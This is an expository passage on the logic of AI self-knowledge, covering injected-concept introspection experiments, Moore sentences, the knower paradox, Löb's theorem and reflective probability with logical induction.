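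In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) intervened inside the network instead. He found a pattern of activations that represents a concept, such as "bread", added it to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation, and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 performed best, detecting and naming the concept in about 20% of trials at the most favourable layer and injection strength.

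Two controls support this result. Opus 4.1 made no false reports in trials without an injection, and injections did not make it answer "yes" to unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no". In the successful trials, the model also reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, so it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own text.

The model often misses injected concepts but rarely reports one that isn't there. When it reports one, there probably is one, but its failure to report one is very weak evidence that there is none. Positive introspection would require the model to notice such states every time. The experiment also tests whether the model detects an artificial disturbance, which is different from knowing whether it knows a fact.

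In another test, Lindsey put an out-of-place word into the model's reply and asked the model whether it had meant to write that word. Normally the model answered that the word was an accident. When Lindsey had also injected the matching concept into its earlier activations, it often accepted the word as intended and sometimes made up a reason. Its answer depended on its internal state, as introspection requires, but its confident claim about its own past was false. A logic that can't represent false beliefs about one's own knowledge or intentions is poorly suited to describing such errors.

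### Truths that a model cannot believe

Even an agent with perfect introspection can't believe every truth about itself. For example, a developer can know that "This conversation is an evaluation, and the model does not believe that it is" (*test* ∧ ¬B *test*), but in KD45 the model can't believe this. If it did, it would believe both *test* and ¬B *test*. By positive introspection, if it believed *test*, it would also believe B *test*. It would then believe both B *test* and ¬B *test*, which consistency rules out.

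Sentences of this form are called Moore sentences, after the philosopher G. E. Moore. Yamada (2026), in *The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, proves that in KD45 and S5, any sentence φ that no agent can believe is equivalent to the Moore sentence "φ, and the agent does not believe φ". Without positive introspection, an agent with consistent beliefs can believe a Moore sentence, but only when it is false.

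Telling the model the truth doesn't help. If the developer announces "this is an evaluation, and you don't believe it", the second half becomes false once the model believes the first.

Moore sentences mention the model's beliefs but don't refer to themselves. The sentence S, "This model will not assent to this sentence," does refer to itself. If the model assents to S, it has assented to a falsehood, and if it doesn't, it has failed to assent to a truth. Neither case is a contradiction, because nothing guarantees that a model assents to all truths and only to truths. An observer who sees the model decline can safely assert S, but the model cannot.

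### The knower paradox

A contradiction does follow if we replace assent with knowledge. David Kaplan and Richard Montague published the knower paradox in 1960. A simple version uses a sentence S that amounts to "the model does not know this sentence":

1. S ↔ ¬K S, by the construction of S.
2. K S → S, by factivity.
3. K S → ¬K S, from lines 1 and 2.
4. ¬K S, because line 3 rules out K S.
5. S, from lines 1 and 4.
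6. K S, because we have just proved S, and by knowledge generalization the model knows whatever we can prove.

Lines 4 and 6 contradict each other. The argument uses neither introspection principle, so a logic that drops both is still inconsistent if it contains S and keeps factivity and knowledge generalization.

This doesn't make ordinary S5 inconsistent. In the formal language, K applies to formulas, and a formula cannot contain a name for itself. The proof shows only that, for a basic proposition S, no S5 structure makes S ↔ ¬K S true at every world. The paradox arises only when the language can refer to its own sentences, as English can, and as arithmetic can once we code sentences as numbers.

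Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, argues that a logic without self-reference is unsuitable for people or advanced AI systems because they can reason about self-referential sentences. One of his arguments is that epistemic logicians already allow self-reference when they define φ as common knowledge if φ is true and everyone knows that φ is common knowledge. But the defined term never occurs under a negation in this definition, and such definitions always have a solution. S ↔ ¬K S has no solution because it puts S under a negation, so accepting common knowledge doesn't commit anyone to accepting S.

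### Löb's theorem and trust in oneself

A related result limits how far an agent can trust its own reasoning. It comes from Martin Löb, who was answering a question by Leon Henkin about mathematical sentences that assert their own provability. Löb showed that a system of arithmetic can prove "if φ is provable, then φ is true" only when it can already prove φ itself. Raymond Smullyan later applied the result to belief. If an agent believes that its believing φ would guarantee φ, then it believes φ:

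B(B φ → φ) → B φ.

The proof needs distribution, positive introspection, and belief in whatever we can prove. It also needs a self-referential sentence ψ that amounts to "if the agent believes this sentence, then φ".

1. The agent believes B φ → φ. This is the assumption.
2. The agent believes ψ ↔ (B ψ → φ), by the construction of ψ.
3. The agent can reason that if it believed ψ, it would believe B ψ → φ, by line 2. It would also believe B ψ, by positive introspection, and would therefore believe φ. So it believes B ψ → B φ.
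4. From lines 1 and 3, the agent believes B ψ → φ.
5. By line 2, the agent then believes ψ.
6. By positive introspection, the agent believes B ψ.
7. From lines 4 and 6, the agent believes φ.

The proof works for any φ, so an agent that trusted its beliefs on every subject would have to believe everything, including that Sydney is the capital of Australia. If φ is a contradiction, B φ → φ means only that the agent doesn't believe φ, so even an agent of this kind that trusts only in its own consistency ends up believing a contradiction. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the corresponding result for mathematical systems.

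KD45 implies that agents have consistent beliefs and believe that their beliefs are consistent. Ahrenbach shows that adding sentences like ψ therefore makes the logic inconsistent. He proposes dropping an axiom, but would not give up factivity for knowledge without a much fuller philosophical defence.

The theorem doesn't force an actual language model to believe everything, because models' answers don't satisfy the laws the proof requires. It matters more for designing an agent that reasons by proof and can trust its own conclusions, or those of a successor that reasons the same way.

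Löb's theorem can also be useful to such agents. Ahrenbach mentions work by Barasz and colleagues on programs that play the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose each program can read the other's code and cooperates if it can prove that both will cooperate. Then one can prove that if mutual cooperation is provable, it will happen. By Löb's theorem, mutual cooperation is therefore provable, so both programs find the proof and cooperate.

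### Probabilities about one's own probabilities

Degrees of belief offer a way to keep most of an agent's self-knowledge. The problem first reappears in a new form. Suppose an agent assents to a sentence when its probability is at least 0.5, and let S be the sentence "my probability for this sentence is below 0.5", so that S ↔ P(S) < 0.5. Suppose also that the agent always knows on which side of 0.5 its probabilities lie:

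- If P(S) is below 0.5, the agent is certain of this. It is therefore certain of S, so P(S) = 1.
- If P(S) is at least 0.5, the agent is certain of this too. It is therefore certain that S is false, so P(S) = 0.

Both cases lead to a contradiction. No formula in the earlier structures could refer to itself, so an agent could know its own probabilities exactly, as state-determined probability requires.

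Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and colleagues (2013), in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, showed that an agent can have almost the same self-knowledge without contradiction. Their reflection principle applies to every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b:

If a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(φ) < b) = 1.

The inner P is a symbol in the agent's language for its own probabilities. The agent is certain that its probability for φ lies in any open interval containing the actual value. It can locate the value to within a thousandth or a billionth, but may be unable to tell whether the value is exactly 0.5 or very slightly less.

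This small tolerance is enough to deal with S. If P(S) were below 0.5, the principle would make the agent certain of that, which would give P(S) = 1 as before. If P(S) were above 0.5, the agent would be certain of that, which would give P(S) = 0. That leaves exactly 0.5. The principle applies only to ranges with P(S) strictly inside them, so it doesn't make the agent certain whether P(S) is below 0.5. The agent therefore gives a probability of 0.5 to both S and "P(S) is below 0.5". It is certain that P(S) ≥ 0.499 but only 50% confident that P(S) ≥ 0.5.

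The tolerance has a stranger effect at the extremes of probability. Let T be the sentence "my probability for this sentence is below 1". If P(T) were below 1, the agent would be certain of that, and therefore certain of T, so P(T) would be 1. This is a contradiction, so P(T) must be 1, and the agent is certain of a false sentence about itself. It is also certain that P(T) is above 0.999, and above every other number less than 1. Its error about P(T) is therefore smaller than any positive fraction, but not zero.

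Christiano and colleagues proved with a fixed-point theorem that coherent probabilities satisfying the principle exist, but the proof doesn't show how to compute them. Garrabrant and colleagues' logical induction algorithm, which sets probabilities like market prices, achieves something similar in the long run. An example is a series of sentences, one for each day, that amount to "today's price of this sentence is below 50 cents". If the prices stayed clearly below 50 cents, the sentences would be true, and traders could profit by buying them. If the prices stayed clearly above, the sentences would be false, and traders could profit by selling. The prices therefore converge to 50 cents.
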